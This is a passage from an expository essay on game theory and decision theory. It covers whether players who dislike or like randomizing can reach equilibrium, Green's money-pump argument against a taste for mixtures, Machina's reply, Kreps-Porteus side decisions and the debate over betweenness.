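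People who like randomizing over gains may dislike it over losses, according to early results mentioned in Agranov and Ortoleva's survey. In Crawford's game Row only gains and Column only loses, so if this pattern holds up, Column could be the player who refuses to mix.

### Experiments with games

In the only experiment on games that the survey describes in any detail, Marina Agranov, Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen asked people to make the same decision 20 times, with one decision chosen at random for payment. Some decisions were choices between lotteries, and others were moves in games, with or without uncertainty about the opponent. Many people varied their moves, and those who randomized in one setting tended to do so in the others. People seem to divide into those who mix and those who always choose the same option.

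This shows that individuals sometimes mix in games. The average behavior of a group cannot show this, because if two thirds of the Row players in an experiment play up, each of them may still be playing a pure strategy, as in an equilibrium in beliefs. Individual mixing does not show that the game has an equilibrium, because an equilibrium also requires each player's mixture to be a best reply to the other's.

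In Crawford's game with *r* = 2, a Column who faces cautious Rows should choose left less than 2/3 of the time, so average play can show that risk attitudes matter. It is much harder to tell which attitude the Rows have. A Row who subtracts a quarter of the variance is indifferent between up and down when left has probability 0.607, but refuses to mix. A Row with exponential utility and a similar degree of caution is indifferent at 0.616, and the game has an equilibrium. An experimenter would need more than 10,000 independent plays to tell these two frequencies apart with reasonable confidence.

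It would be better to tell Row the probability of left and offer a slider between up and down. Even then, the Row who subtracts a quarter of the variance loses only 0.002 by mixing, or a fifth of a cent if the payoffs are in dollars. Experiments can detect a strong dislike of mixing, but noise in the data would hide the mild dislike that is already enough to rule out an exact equilibrium.

### A trap for people who like mixtures

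Even if people liked every mixture, they might be wrong to. The economist Jerry Green argued in 1987 that a person whose preferences are not quasi-convex can be led to make "book against himself", accepting a series of gambles that each look acceptable but together leave him with a result dominated by refusing them all.

The fund manager who goes by the lower of two partners' ratings can fall into this trap. This manager values a one-in-three chance of 9 dollars at 2 dollars, the same as a sure 2 dollars, but values a fair coin toss between the two at 2.41. Suppose the manager owns a ticket for the coin toss. After the coin lands, the manager holds either the 2 dollars or the chance of 9, each worth 2 to the manager. A trader then offers to exchange it for a new ticket of the same kind with every prize 10 cents smaller. The manager values the new ticket at 2.37 and so accepts, whichever way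 the coin landed.

The manager now has the original ticket with smaller prizes. The trader can be sure of succeeding eight times in a row, which takes 80 cents off every prize. Someone with quasi-convex preferences would refuse the new ticket whenever the coin had landed on the better result, because they never prefer a toss between two results to the better one.

The argument assumes that the manager takes each offer as it comes. A manager who foresaw the trader's offers could avoid the loss by arranging in advance to be bound by the first toss. The argument also assumes that, once the coin has landed, only what can still happen counts.

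### Machina's reply

Mark Machina rejected this second assumption in 1989. He proposed that people keep taking into account the risks they have already borne. Someone who does so sticks to the original plan, so the trader gains nothing.

The manager refuses the exchange whichever way the coin has landed. If it has landed on the sure 2 dollars, keeping them leaves the whole lottery as the original toss, worth 2.41. Exchanging them would make it a one-half chance of the gamble for 9 dollars and a one-half chance of the trader's new ticket, worth only 2.19. If the coin has landed on the gamble, exchanging it would reduce the value of the whole lottery to 2.22.

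In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. After the toss, the losing child asks for another, arguing that the mother prefers tossing to choosing. The mother refuses because the child has already had a fair chance. Her refusal seems sensible, and it depends on a past risk. Many people share her preference for a toss. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's survey, about half the participants in one experiment preferred a mixture when dividing money between themselves and someone else.

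Her case is persuasive partly because fairness gives her a reason to remember the toss. It is less clear why a past gamble over money should affect what 2 dollars are worth now, or how far back such gambles should count. In games, the reply has the drawback described earlier, that what remains of a game no longer determines how people will play it.

### Decisions that cannot wait

David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed that even an expected-utility maximizer can appear to dislike mixtures if some other decision must be made before learning how a lottery turns out.

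Suppose Row must book a trip before learning the result of Crawford's game with *r* = 2. A cheap trip gives a utility of 1 if Row wins 1 or 2, an expensive trip gives a utility of 2 if Row wins 2, and a trip that Row can't pay for gives 0. Row books whichever trip has the higher expected utility, so the value of a lottery is the larger of two averages. This Row has the same preferences as the manager who went by the higher of two partners' ratings, and the game had no equilibrium with that manager.

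If we include the booking in the game, Row has four pure strategies and maximizes expected utility, so Nash's theorem applies and there is an equilibrium again. In equilibrium, Row plays up and books the cheap trip with probability 2/3, and plays down and books the expensive one with probability 1/3, while Column plays left with probability 2/3. Row gets 2/3, whereas the manager got only 5/9 from playing up and down with the same probabilities, because that value was calculated for a single booking, made regardless of how the coin landed.

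Crawford notes that economists often find it inconvenient to model such side decisions, and that leaving them out always pushes the apparent preferences toward quasi-convexity. Some apparent dislike of mixtures, and some cases where no equilibrium seems to exist, may therefore come from an incomplete description of the game.

### What consistency requires

Dekel and colleagues point out that theorists disagree widely about which preferences allow people to carry out their plans. If past risks count, as Machina holds, any preferences allow it. Green requires quasi-convexity, Faruk Gul and Outi Lantto require betweenness, and Peter Hammond requires expected utility itself.

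Green's requirement is that a mixture never rank above the better of its parts, while the condition for existence is that it never rank below the worse. Only betweenness, under which a mixture always ranks between its parts, meets both. But betweenness describes people badly. Coombs and Huang found that people often violate it, as did Camerer and Ho.

The case for betweenness as a standard for rational players is stronger against a taste for mixtures than against a distaste for them. Green's argument gives a person a reason to avoid the taste, because the trader takes that person's money. Ensuring that equilibria exist is not a comparable reason for a player to avoid the distaste, since Row in Crawford's game loses nothing by always choosing the better of up and down, even though this leaves the theorist without a prediction.

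Andrés Perea's *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* (2025) avoids part of this dispute by starting from how a player ranks their own strategies under each belief about the opponents' strategies. It gives conditions, much weaker than expected utility, under which the player's plans stay consistent as the game unfolds. Another set of weak conditions ensures that some strategy is optimal at every point where the player may have to move, given the player's beliefs there. In this framework, players who do not maximize expected utility can be consistent without counting past risks. But these results do not guarantee an equilibrium, because a player's strategy can be optimal given their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong about the other players.
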